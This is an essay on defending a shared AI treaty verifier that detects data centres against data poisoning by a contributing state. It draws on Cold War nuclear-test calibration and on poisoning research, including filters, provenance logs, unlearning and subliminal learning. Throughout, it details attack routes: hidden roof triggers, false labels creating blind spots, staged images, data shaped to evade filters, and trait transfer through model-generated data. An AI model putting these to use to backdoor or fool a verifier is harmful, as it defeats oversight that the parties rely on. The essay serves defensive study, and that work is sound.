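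A vote among models trained on separate contributors' data works well against a hidden trigger. A's model would learn that strips on a roof mean "ordinary industry", but the other six would have no such strips in their training data and would mostly ignore them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection depends on the trigger having no effect on a model trained on clean data. Metal strips that hid a building's heat, for example, would fool all seven models.

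Voting protects less against a blind spot that covers a whole facility design. If only A has examples of river-cooled sites, the other six models may mistake them for water-treatment works even with honest training data. A's lies would then corrupt only one vote, but the verifier might have missed these sites even if A had been honest.

### Judging a state without its own data

In a vote, A's model helps decide the verdicts on A's own sites. The parties could instead check each state's sites with a model trained without that state's examples. For seven states, they would train seven models, and the one used on A's sites would be trained only on examples from the other six. Nothing A sent could then influence a verdict on A, however many examples it poisoned and whether it used false labels, altered images or a trigger. This guarantee also holds with only two states, where the theorems about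 honest majorities don't apply.

It requires strict separation. An update usually starts from the previous version of the model, which may already have learned from A's examples, so the parties would have to maintain a separate line of models for each state. They would also have to check shared code and thresholds in other ways, since a patch from A would affect every model.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this arrangement for treaty verification, so the figures here for lost accuracy are estimates. If every state drew its examples from the same population, sampling error would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Leaving out one of seven equal contributors would then raise the error by about 8 per cent, and leaving out one of two would raise it by about 41 per cent. The loss on A's own designs could be much worse. If A is honest, leaving out its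 data cuts the number of river-cooled examples from 400 to 40, which by the same rule roughly triples the error on that design. If A has labelled its 360 sites falsely, leaving them out can only improve accuracy.

With only two states, B alone would supply the examples for the model that judges A. B has no reason to make that model miss A's violations, but it might want the model to raise false alarms. A could answer each alarm with evidence, but that might reveal the secrets B wanted.

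The parties could recover some of the lost accuracy by running two models on A's sites, one trained with A's data and one without, and raising an alarm if either model does. A's examples could then add alarms but never remove one. Honest examples of river-cooled sites would help the verifier find such sites, and false ones would not affect the model trained without A's data. Using two models would produce more false alarms, since those of both count. A would also have little reason to send honest examples of its own designs, because they could only expose it.

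### Allies and traded favours

Leaving out A's data does not protect the model from A's allies. If A has two allies among the seven contributors, they could mislabel river-cooled sites on its behalf. A and its allies would be a minority, but they could overturn any vote on which the other four disagree. The parties could give each known bloc a single vote, but seven states in three blocs would then have only three votes.

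Rivals might also collude, with A planting a blind spot for B's designs and B planting one for A's. Each would give up some ability to catch the other in exchange for freedom to cheat. The other five states would also lose some ability to catch them, but would get nothing in return. If the treaty had only two parties, such a deal would amount to both of them abandoning it.

To guard against one unknown accomplice, the parties could train six models for judging A, each without data from A and one other state, and raise an alarm if any of the six flags a site. Whoever the accomplice is, one model will have been trained without data from either conspirator. Guarding against two accomplices would take 15 models, each trained on data from only four states. If each model independently flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites by mistake, six models would together flag about 6 per cent and 15 would flag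 about 14 per cent. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figures would probably be lower.

### Making honesty pay

A weighs what it gains from a working verifier against what it gains from a faulty one, and the agreement could change that balance, so A doesn't have to be a fixed enemy. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each player benefits from having an accurate estimate and from the others having bad ones. Without penalties, players always do better by distorting their contributions further, and sharing data becomes useless.

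Their remedy is a fine proportional to the squared distance between a player's contribution and the average of all contributions. The organiser shares each player's fine among the others, so honest players expect to pay nothing overall. In the simplest version of the game, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to lie, if the size of the fine is above

1/((N − 1)² − 1),

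where N is the number of players. This is 1/35 for seven players and 1/3 for three. For two it is 1/0, so no fine is large enough. Two contributions are always equally far from their average, and each player's fine goes to the other, so the payments cancel out.

Dorner and colleagues also tested fines on two larger tasks, recognising handwriting and judging the tone of tweets. When fines were high enough, players did best by adding almost no noise. Honest writers paid little in fines, even though their handwriting differed.

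A second version of the scheme gives suspicious players a noisier answer instead of using money. The researchers later found an error in this result while using a language model to help check their proofs. The scheme fails against a player who cares only about harming the others, because that player can ignore the noisy answer. It also would not suit A and B, since a shared verifier gives both the same answer.

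A more basic problem is that the fines penalize distance from the average, and a blind spot for one rare design may barely change A's overall contribution. An honest A might even pay more than a dishonest one, because truthful examples of river-cooled sites would look unlike anything the other states sent. The training experiments also tested only random noise, not false data about one particular kind of case.

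Schemes that pay people for agreeing with one another have a similar limit. Dorner and colleagues cite a proof that such payments draw out common knowledge rather than the truth, and the purpose of A's buildings is not common knowledge. The agreement could instead require A to pay a fine whenever an inspection proves one of its labels false. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a false label, the fine would have to be more than 20 times what A hoped to gain from it to deter A.

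## Can the parties catch planted examples by curating the data together?

A fine for false labels deters A only if somebody finds them. The parties could look for them through joint curation, which means examining every contribution together before training starts.

### A procedure for joint labelling

The parties would first agree on what each label means, for example that a data centre is any building whose computing equipment can draw more than 20 megawatts. Without a figure like that, A could defend a false label as a difference of opinion.

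Three labellers, one each from A, B and a neutral third party, would then label every image separately. None of them would see the others' labels or learn who sent the image, so they could not defer to the contributor. A's labeller would still recognise A's own buildings, though. An example would enter the collection only if all three agreed; otherwise the parties would set it aside or send inspectors to find out what is in the building. The parties' agreement would also set a minimum number of examples for each kind of site, and each party could reject examples it distrusts.

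How well this works depends on how easily labellers can tell from an image what a site is. Suppose the labellers from B and the third party each mistake one river-cooled data centre in ten for ordinary industry, and their mistakes are independent. A's labeller always gives the false answer. All three then agree on the false label for 1 per cent of A's 360 river-cooled sites, or about four. But if the sites look so much like water-treatment works that the two honest labellers are each wrong eight times in ten, all three agree on the false label for 64 per cent of the sites, or about 230. Real labellers tend to mislabel the same images, so the true figure would probably be higher.

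Only a physical check can settle such cases, and inspectors can't visit 50,000 sites. If they chose at random from all of A's examples, they would need about 415 visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 360 false labels. They would need very few if they chose only from river-cooled sites, because A has to falsify roughly half the labels on a design to change the model's answer on it. Five random visits to a group with half its labels false have a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one. A hidden trigger is harder to find this way, because with 250 false labels among 50,000, inspectors would need about 600 random visits for the same 95 per cent chance, unless somebody noticed the strips on the roofs and grouped the sites by them.

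The right to reject examples needs limits. If it were absolute, A could strike out B's 40 correct examples of river-cooled sites and create the blind spot without submitting anything false. An objection should therefore lead to a check instead of a deletion. If A refuses to let inspectors in, the parties could drop the example, but the verifier would lose its chance to learn the design. A better rule would make the verifier report "cannot judge" for any kind of site whose quota of checked examples is unfilled. A could then no longer get a clean report by refusing visits, at least for designs that B knows about.

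### The threshold treaty and its calibration data

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with data that each had to supply about itself. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to check the other mainly by recording seismic waves from far away. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists turn such a recording into a yield. They measure the explosion's magnitude M, then solve

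M = a + b log q + c

for q, the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and c corrects for the rock under the test site.

The Americans had worked out a and b largely from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The older, colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through, so an explosion there looks bigger. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives b as 0.79, and published estimates of how much the Soviet rock adds to the magnitude are close to 0.35. With those values, ignoring the difference would overstate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.79), or 2.8, and make a 150-kiloton test look like 416 kilotons. Correcting for half the difference would still give 250. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula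 put their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

To find c, the negotiators relied on data from the state being monitored. The treaty's protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required each side to describe the geology of its testing areas, including the rock's density and porosity and the depth of the water table. Each side also had to give the yield, time, depth and location of two tests in every geologically distinct area.

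A false calibration yield would have worked much like a false training label. If the Soviet Union had reported a 150-kiloton test as 100 kilotons, the Americans would have underestimated every later test in that area by a third, and a 225-kiloton explosion would have seemed to comply. In a message to the Senate (Reagan Library, 1987), President Reagan called the data exchange "inadequate, and unverifiable". The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in the *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study that the treaty provided no independent check on the calibration yields, and that many experts questioned the value of the data without one.

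The exchange also came very late. It was due when the two countries ratified the treaty, but the United States did not seek ratification, so it took place only in June 1988. Until then, the Americans had to estimate c themselves. According to van der Vink and Paine, a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed in 1977 that estimates of Soviet yields needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate a Soviet test. From 1981, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

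The *Executive Summary* counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200, whose central estimates might exceed the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. By contrast, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* claimed that the Carter White House saw violations in the old estimates and so ordered a new method that halved the estimates. It also claimed that the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests within a year of the change.

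### The Joint Verification Experiment

At their summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each country would let the other measure a nuclear explosion on its territory. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the project was the first on which scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together.

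The American method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The hole must be placed precisely, because a one-metre error in the distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. The Soviet side said it could not drill that precisely, so the United States flew in seven large planeloads of drilling equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*.

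In Nevada the cables measured about 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, showed the planned 140 kilotons. If 140 was right, the cables read 11 to 16 per cent too high, well within the 30 per cent error that the United States claimed for them. The American negotiator said that neither side had a problem with the result.

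In the experiment, each side measured the yield itself and could compare it with seismic recordings of the same explosion. This determines c for the site without relying on the host's word. Officials usually quoted an uncertainty factor of 2, which means that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. Before the experiment, the *Executive Summary* estimated that combining several kinds of seismic wave would reduce the factor to about 1.5, and that also calibrating the site would reduce it to about 1.3. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, the range would shrink from 75–300 to 115–195 kilotons.

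Combining measurements reduces only random error, so the error from a wrong value of c remains however many recordings are combined. This error is also more useful to a cheat. A host that had planted a wrong correction could exploit it every time, whereas nobody can plan a violation around random error, because it is as likely to make a test look bigger as smaller.

Later evidence suggested that the Soviet figures were sound. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of these with recordings from Norway, and the seismic estimates were within 30 per cent of the published yields. Adding the Soviet figures also barely changed the relation between magnitude and yield in *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. The two countries ratified the treaty in December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control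 and Non-Proliferation attributes to the success of the joint experiments.

The measurements left several disputes unresolved. On the day of the second explosion, the White House claimed that the experiments had proved CORRTEX effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Van der Vink and Paine thought calibrated seismic methods would work as well. They also pointed out that CORRTEX can't detect a secret test, because someone has to install the cable beforehand. They argued that some American officials favoured it for that reason, since it would slow progress towards a complete ban. They were not neutral either, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

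The United States also refused to publish the yields of the Soviet joint test and five earlier Soviet tests, although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to their release. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, outside scientists Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) estimated the joint test's yield at 118 kilotons, using four stations within 750 kilometres, but they had no official figure to compare it with. In 1990, an American report to Congress still said that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

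### What carries over to a shared verifier

If B's inspectors measure the power going into a riverside building, B no longer has to trust A's label for it. The nuclear case suggests that joint measurement can replace trust in each other's contributions even between states that accuse each other of cheating.

Joint curation catches planted examples only where the parties take measurements. The protocol asked for calibration tests in every distinct kind of rock, and A and B would likewise need checked examples of every design. The 1988 visitors measured explosions that their hosts had announced. But A will not announce an undeclared data centre, so B or a lottery should choose which contributed sites to inspect.

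The other difference is the amount of work. Two explosions took months of preparation, while an update to the verifier has 100,000 examples. Checking a building is much easier than measuring a nuclear explosion, but the parties could still check only a small share of the examples. Those would serve as the trusted set that theorists recommend for choosing between conflicting labels.

### Automatic filters

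A program can help inspectors decide where to look by flagging unusual examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) introduced an influential early filter. The defender trains a model on the suspect collection and records its features for each example. For each label, the filter subtracts the average features and finds the direction in which the examples vary most. Planted examples share something that honest ones lack, so they tend to lie far out in this direction. The filter deletes the most extreme examples, one and a half times as many as the defender suspects were planted, and the defender retrains the model on the rest.

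The filter was tested on CIFAR-10, with planted pictures making up 5 or 10 per cent of those under the target label. It removed many, and often all, of the planted pictures. The retrained models misread pictures with the trigger at a rate within 1 percentage point of a clean model's.

A's contribution would be harder to spot because it is so small. Tran and colleagues proved that their method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

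6σ²/ε,

where σ² limits how widely each group varies and ε is the planted share. At a share of 5 per cent, the groups have to be 11σ apart. If 90,000 of the examples in A and B's collection have the label "ordinary industry", A's 360 false ones make up 0.4 per cent, and the required distance is 39σ. The filter may succeed at shorter distances, but the proof no longer promises it.

Newer filters do better. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates how honest examples vary, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort, then rescales the features so that planted examples stand out more. It removed backdoors where earlier filters could not find the planted examples. In *Towards a Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2023), Qi, Xie and colleagues mixed deliberately mislabelled examples into the training data. This stops the model from learning ordinary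 patterns but leaves the link between trigger and planted answer intact, so examples whose labels the model still predicts are suspicious. Their method beat 14 others in tests on 14 kinds of attack.

Members of the same team also showed how filters fail. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), they designed planted examples whose features blended in with those of honest ones, and the backdoors still worked. Insiders who know a filter can also shape their data to get past it. For that reason, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that AI companies might have to keep details of their filters secret from most of their own staff.

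Filters struggle to catch blind spots without a trigger because they look for unusual examples, and unusual examples are often true. Jagielski and colleagues found that existing defences had limited success against their attacks on natural groups. In A and B's collection, B's 40 river-cooled sites would look odd among the other data centres because they are the only ones without hot roofs. A filter that deleted the oddest examples under each label could delete exactly the 40 that contradict A. If a party creates a blind spot by leaving examples out, the data contains no planted examples for a filter to find.

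A filter would be safer if it only chose sites for inspection and didn't delete examples itself. B could then run a secret filter on its own computers once A had submitted its examples and could no longer change them. A might suspect B of abusing a secret filter, but a flagged example would only lead to a visit, which would confirm the label if it was honest. The parties would need to cap the number of visits, or B could use them for spying.

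The parties could rehearse to learn how many planted examples their curation catches. One team would plant examples in a copy of the collection and another would look for them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading AI models. If the searchers found 45 of 50 planted examples, their detection rate would be 90 per cent for tricks of that kind. But A would have little reason to use its best ideas in a rehearsal, so the rate against a real attempt could be much lower.

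### Examples made by a contributor's own model

Curators look for something wrong in the content of an example. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data in which they could find no sign of it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to favour owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

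The same thing happened with a more serious trait. One model had learned to give harmful answers after training on insecure code. The researchers had it produce lists of numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on what was left gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for the original. Language models asked to inspect the data could not reliably detect the hidden traits.

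The effect generally appeared only if both models had started from the same base model, and some algebra shows why. Suppose two copies start with the same weights, and training shifts the first copy's weights by a small amount d. Its output for some input then changes by about Jd, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the second copy now learns to imitate that output, with a penalty on the squared difference, its first step changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is again the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the direction of d, multiply the two together:

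d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the second copy never moves away from the first, whatever the input is about. The argument fails for a model with different starting weights because its J is different. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version, also for a single small step, but it does not determine how much of a trait is transferred.

A and B's updates meet this condition because they start from the current verifier, and A may hold a copy. A could train its copy to miss river-cooled sites, then use it to generate images of warehouses or to assign probability scores to real images. Even if curators found every example harmless and correct, training on them could still nudge the verifier towards A's version.

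Nobody seems to have tested this on a model that judges satellite or thermal images. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect in a small network for handwritten digits, so it is not limited to language models. But they trained that network on many decimal scores per picture. A yes-or-no label carries very little information, and one that B has confirmed independently carries almost none about A's model. The risk therefore comes mainly from synthetic images, written descriptions and numerical scores. The parties could refuse all three from contributors and accept only camera images with jointly agreed labels. If they needed synthetic images of rare designs, they could jointly generate them using a model unrelated to the verifier.

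Forethought suggests that companies treat any data generated partway through training with extra caution. It also asks whether an attacker with access to the weights could search for innocent-looking data that pushes a model in a chosen direction. If such a search works with real photographs, banning synthetic data would not be enough, and the parties would also need to keep A from seeing the exact weights that the next update starts from.

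### Inspection without giving away secrets

The verifier would learn most from images and power records of A's least familiar buildings, which A probably also has the most reason to hide. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the Soviet Union had the same concern about CORRTEX, objecting at first that such close access might let the United States spy on its nuclear secrets, but had dropped this objection before the joint experiments.

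One answer is to limit what the visitors' instruments can record. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors of fixed resolution. The observed state may inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. Inspectors at one of A's buildings could likewise bring only a power meter and a low-resolution thermal camera, and report only whether the building meets the agreed definition of a data centre. The inspectors would not need to see the chips or learn what the chips compute.

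That would settle the label, but the model also needs the evidence that goes with it. B can photograph the building from orbit, so A loses little by sharing a thermal image. Power records are more sensitive, because hourly figures might reveal when A trains a large model. A could offer monthly totals instead, but hourly variation may be what distinguishes a river-cooled data centre from a water-treatment works.

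The parties could also use a substitute for real sites. The *Executive Summary* noted that the two countries could calibrate a test site by exchanging nuclear devices of known yield. In the same way, A and B could build a small river-cooled data centre together, run it at known loads and photograph it through the year. It would contain no secrets, and both would know the right label for each image. But all the images would show one building, and A could make its real sites look different.

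Finally, A could send its images and records to a sealed processor that trains the model without revealing them to anyone. B's labellers could not see them, so inspectors would have to certify each label on site. B would also need proof that the files in the processor came from the building its inspectors had visited.

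## What does a record of where the data came from prove?

A provenance record is a tamper-evident account of where an item of data came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. If B's inspectors photograph a building and certify its label, the record lets B check months later that the same photograph and label went into training. It does not show that the photograph represents the building fairly.

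### From the camera to the collection

The record starts at the sensor. Suppose the parties jointly control a satellite whose thermal camera holds a secret number, its private key. For each image, the camera computes a hash, a short string of digits that identifies the file. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash. The camera combines the hash with its private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this camera signed this image. If the camera also signs the time and its position, changing either one later makes the signature invalid.

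A signature exposes changes to an image, but it can't reveal that somebody has removed an image from the collection. For that, the parties need a shared log to which they can only add entries. Each new entry updates a running fingerprint of the whole log:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is the hash function. Every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it, so A can't change or delete an old entry without changing every later fingerprint. If A and B each keep a copy of the latest one, either can detect the change.

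The log also records labels and edits. A labeller who marks a building as a water-treatment works signs that label together with the image's hash. If someone later crops the image or corrects the label, the old entry stays and the new one refers back to it. This means A can't deny having supplied a label, or claim that B changed it.

Much of this is standard advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends signing the original data and having whoever changes it sign the new version. An append-only ledger should ensure that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. Operators should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

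These measures work best against outsiders who tamper with data after somebody has accepted it. Some large image collections, for example, are only lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its pictures, and according to the NSA guidance, an effective attack on one collection can cost as little as $60. A hash of each picture, recorded when the curator first listed it, would expose the replacement.

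The guidance addresses organisations that use AI in their own operations, not rivals that share one system. Some measures that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would suit rivals better. Several parties would have to approve any change to the data, each file could be written only once, and copies kept in different places could be compared regularly. They also recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example, which would help A and B exclude examples made with a copy of the verifier. But A is in the position of an outside supplier, and they say researchers still need to work out how such a supplier could credibly assure a buyer that its data is sound.

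### Checking what the model was trained on

A perfect log of how the data was collected is of little use if whoever runs the training can secretly add other examples. To check for this, B could repeat the run and compare the final weights, but even without tampering, two runs rarely match exactly, and repeating the training of a very large model is expensive.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explores a check that takes less computation. The trainer gives the checker a transcript containing the data, training code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The checker then tests whether that transcript could have produced the final model.

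The trainer must first commit to an order for the examples. It hashes each of the n examples, adds a random number r, and hashes everything together to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁), …, H(dₙ), r).

The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order. The trainer therefore can't pick a harmful order, as Shumailov and colleagues did, or design an example for the exact weights the model will have when it reaches that example. For data that arrives in batches, like A and B's updates, Choi and colleagues suggest a new seed for each batch. Their scheme lets the trainer choose r, which would allow it to try many orders and keep the one it prefers, so rivals should draw r jointly.

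The next test relies on a quirk of training. A model remembers an example best just after training on it, and the memory then fades. At each checkpoint, the checker computes

memorisation = average penalty on unseen examples − penalty on this example.

If the trainer used an example when it claims it did, this score should jump at the next checkpoint. Testing 1 per cent of the examples takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. If something looks wrong, the checker can rerun the training from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the resulting weights are close to the reported ones.

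Choi and colleagues tried several cheats on a language model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. When they spliced two training runs together, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the model showed no memorisation of examples from before the join. When they invented checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the usual pattern of memorisation was missing. The test could also detect when the trainer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of a segment's examples.

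Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because the checker can't test the model's memory of examples it has never seen. In one experiment, the researchers added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of a segment of ordinary web text. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining on it confirmed the mismatch. But 5 per cent of a segment is about 25 million tokens, almost 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study. Choi and colleagues' method misses the two cheats that would suit A best if A ran the training. They say it does not detect small additions and so cannot spot an inserted backdoor. It also misses small direct changes to the weights.

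A and B could run a much stricter check. Choi and colleagues ruled out repeating whole training runs because a government that did this for every AI developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. A and B have only one model to check, and an update of 100,000 examples is small, so B could retrain every segment. A could then hide only changes small enough to pass for differences between machines. If the parties could make training exactly repeatable, each could run the update on its own computers and compare a hash of the final weights. Banerjee and Aarne call repeatable training a promising direction that needs more research.

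Progress since 2023 has been limited. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists partly repeating the training as one way states could check each other's large AI projects. It still lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open problem. It also calls for small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard, and A and B could train the verifier on one.

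Even a perfect check would establish only that the model was trained on the accepted examples and no others. If those examples include A's 360 false labels, the check would confirm that the model was trained on them.

### Real images of staged scenes

A signed image of a river-cooled data centre, with a signed label calling it a water-treatment works, passes every check described so far. The signatures prove which camera took the picture and who supplied the label, but not that the label is correct. The same limit applies to content credentials, which are signed notes on a file's origin and editing. According to the NSA guidance, they help people judge whether a file is authentic, but cannot alone show that its content is "true".

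A can also stage what the sensor records. If it switches off most of its servers before the satellite passes, the camera will take and sign a real image of a cool building. A sealed power meter may give accurate readings for one cable while an unmetered cable carries most of the supply.

Staging is even harder to challenge when the label is true. A could build several water-treatment works, rather than pick existing ones, and give them the same layout as its data centres and an equally warm outflow. It could then send hundreds of images of them. The camera's signature would be valid, and an inspector who visited would confirm the label. B might discover from the positions in the record that 360 images depict only 20 buildings. The parties could then limit how many images of one building enter the collection.

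Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with template matching, the method behind the warhead detector in the Underhanded C Contest. The reference pattern comes from one warhead that everybody has to accept as real. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser built a prototype from about $700 worth of parts and tested it with a cobalt source in place of a warhead. The prototype calculates a distance between two patterns, which is small when they match. The distance averaged 0.004 when they measured the cobalt again, and 0.016 when they placed a weak caesium source beside it. A limit of 0.010 reliably separated the two cases, although the caesium added only about 7 per cent to the radiation count.

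The prototype can therefore show whether two objects match, but not whether the reference is a warhead. Kütt and colleagues start from a "trusted reference item". In a real inspection, the host would supply that item and not let anyone look inside. If the host supplied a fake, every copy of the fake would pass.

One remedy is for the inspectors to choose the reference themselves, at random, from missiles on active duty. The host can't predict their choice, so to cheat it would have to arm many of its missiles with fakes, which would weaken its defences. If one missile in ten carried a fake, the chance of choosing three fakes in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. The inspectors would then have to seal each chosen warhead and watch it until the measurement, or the host could swap it on the way. They could also check that the reference contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. That would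 rule out fakes with too little plutonium, but the host would have to accept another measurement.

The same reasoning suggests taking the verifier's reference examples from sites that A relies on for real work, because A would lose something by altering those sites. But B can only choose among sites it knows about.

### Tracing a miss to its source

The log can help explain a blind spot only after somebody, perhaps with an informer's help, finds a site that the verifier wrongly passed. The parties can then look for the training examples that caused the mistake and use the log to see who sent them.

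*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to trace a model's mistake back to its training data. The program starts with one input that the model misclassified and groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights. It then uses a quick form of unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the effect of chosen data, to find groups that didn't contribute to the mistake. It discards those groups and repeats the process until only the suspicious examples remain.

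In tests on six kinds of attack against image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples the method picked out were planted, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of all planted examples. An older method, which estimates the influence of each example separately, scored below 69 per cent on both measures against a simple backdoor. Separate estimates are unreliable because a single planted example usually has little effect without the others.

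Suppose A has planted 250 examples of data centres with metal strips on their roofs. At these rates, the program would find about 242 of them and wrongly pick out about four honest examples. If the log shows that nearly all 246 came from A, the few mistakes hardly weaken the case against A. A case built on two or three examples would be much weaker. Shan and colleagues stress that errors in tracing could lead to false accusations.

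The false-label attacks in the tests all used triggers, so the program might do worse on mislabelled river-cooled sites. The parties may not need the program for these sites, because once they know the verifier misses that design, they can look up every river-cooled site in the collection and check its label. If A left its sites out of the collection, there are no planted examples to trace.

Other attacks may also defeat tracing. Banerjee and Aarne point to recent work in which poisoned data got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was targeting. They still think searching for the cause of a known fault is easier than searching for every possible fault. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose what they describe as the first method for identifying the participants responsible for poisoning in federated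 learning. They also found that existing defences often achieve little when participants' data differ widely, as A's and B's would.

### Error or intent

Finding A's false labels does not prove that A lied, even if every error favours A. Honest mistakes can also favour A, because a labeller who has never seen a river-cooled data centre is much more likely to mistake it for a waterworks than the other way round. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or harm A, ten wrong labels would all favour A by chance only once in 1,024 cases. Since they may not be equally likely, ten such errors are weaker evidence of lying than that figure suggests.

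The log can narrow the possibilities. If one badly trained office signed all ten labels and made similar mistakes about buildings that A had no reason to hide, error is a good explanation. If a labeller first entered "data centre" and a senior official changed it, A has more to explain. A careful state would decide on its labels in private and log only the final version, so the parties would learn more if all labelling was done on a shared system.

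According to the NSA guidance, a slow decline in performance suggests that the world has changed since training, while a sudden, large change suggests an attack. This doesn't help much with a planted blind spot, since the verifier's overall performance may not change.

The agreement could do without proof of intent to deceive, much as it could for deniable bugs in code. Any contributor with more than an agreed number of false labels would have to pay for inspections of similar sites.

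### Undoing the damage

Deleting the planted examples from the training data doesn't change the verifier, because they have already affected its weights. Suppose A's first false labels entered in update 4, and the parties discovered them after update 9. If the parties had kept every version of the model and the data for each update, they could go back to version 3 and repeat the next six updates without the false labels. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a copy of the model at every training step, but warn that storage would probably be a serious bottleneck. Repeating the updates requires only one saved copy per update.

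Retraining works badly if the parties have found only some of the planted examples. Schoepf (2024), in *Potion*, reports that removing the known examples and retraining from scratch repaired only 40.68 per cent of the damage, because the model learned the trigger again from the rest. His proposed unlearning method repaired 93.72 per cent, compared with 83.41 per cent for an earlier one. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, also describes unlearning as a way to clean up a model after a poisoning attack. But Schoepf was testing his own method, and even a 93.72 per cent repair might leave A a usable blind spot.

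If a log records who contributed each training example, the parties can remove everything A sent and retrain the verifier on the rest. This removes even the planted examples nobody has noticed, but the verifier also loses A's legitimate examples.

Correcting false labels is better than deleting the examples. Once inspectors have established that A's 360 sites are data centres, the corrected examples and B's 40 give the verifier 400 good examples of the design it used to miss. Correctly labelled data centres with metal strips would similarly train the model to ignore the strips.

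Attackers can exploit deletion too, so A should not be free to withdraw its examples whenever it likes. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists research on planting backdoors through unlearning.

### What arrival dates can guarantee

A log also records when each example arrived. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, use these arrival times to limit an attack by how long it lasts, however many examples it contains. They measure an attack's earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between its first and last planted examples. They assume that an attacker can choose when to send an example but can't give it a false date, a condition that a shared log would meet.

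Under this defence, the parties train a new model for each period and let the most recent ones vote. Suppose they update the verifier every year, train each model only on that year's data, and let the last nine vote. If all nine would call a site a data centre without an attack, an attack that began within the last four years can change at most four votes, so the verdict stands by at least 5 to 4. This holds whether A planted 250 examples or 25,000. If each model learned from two years of data, an attack spread over four years could affect five models and reverse the verdict.

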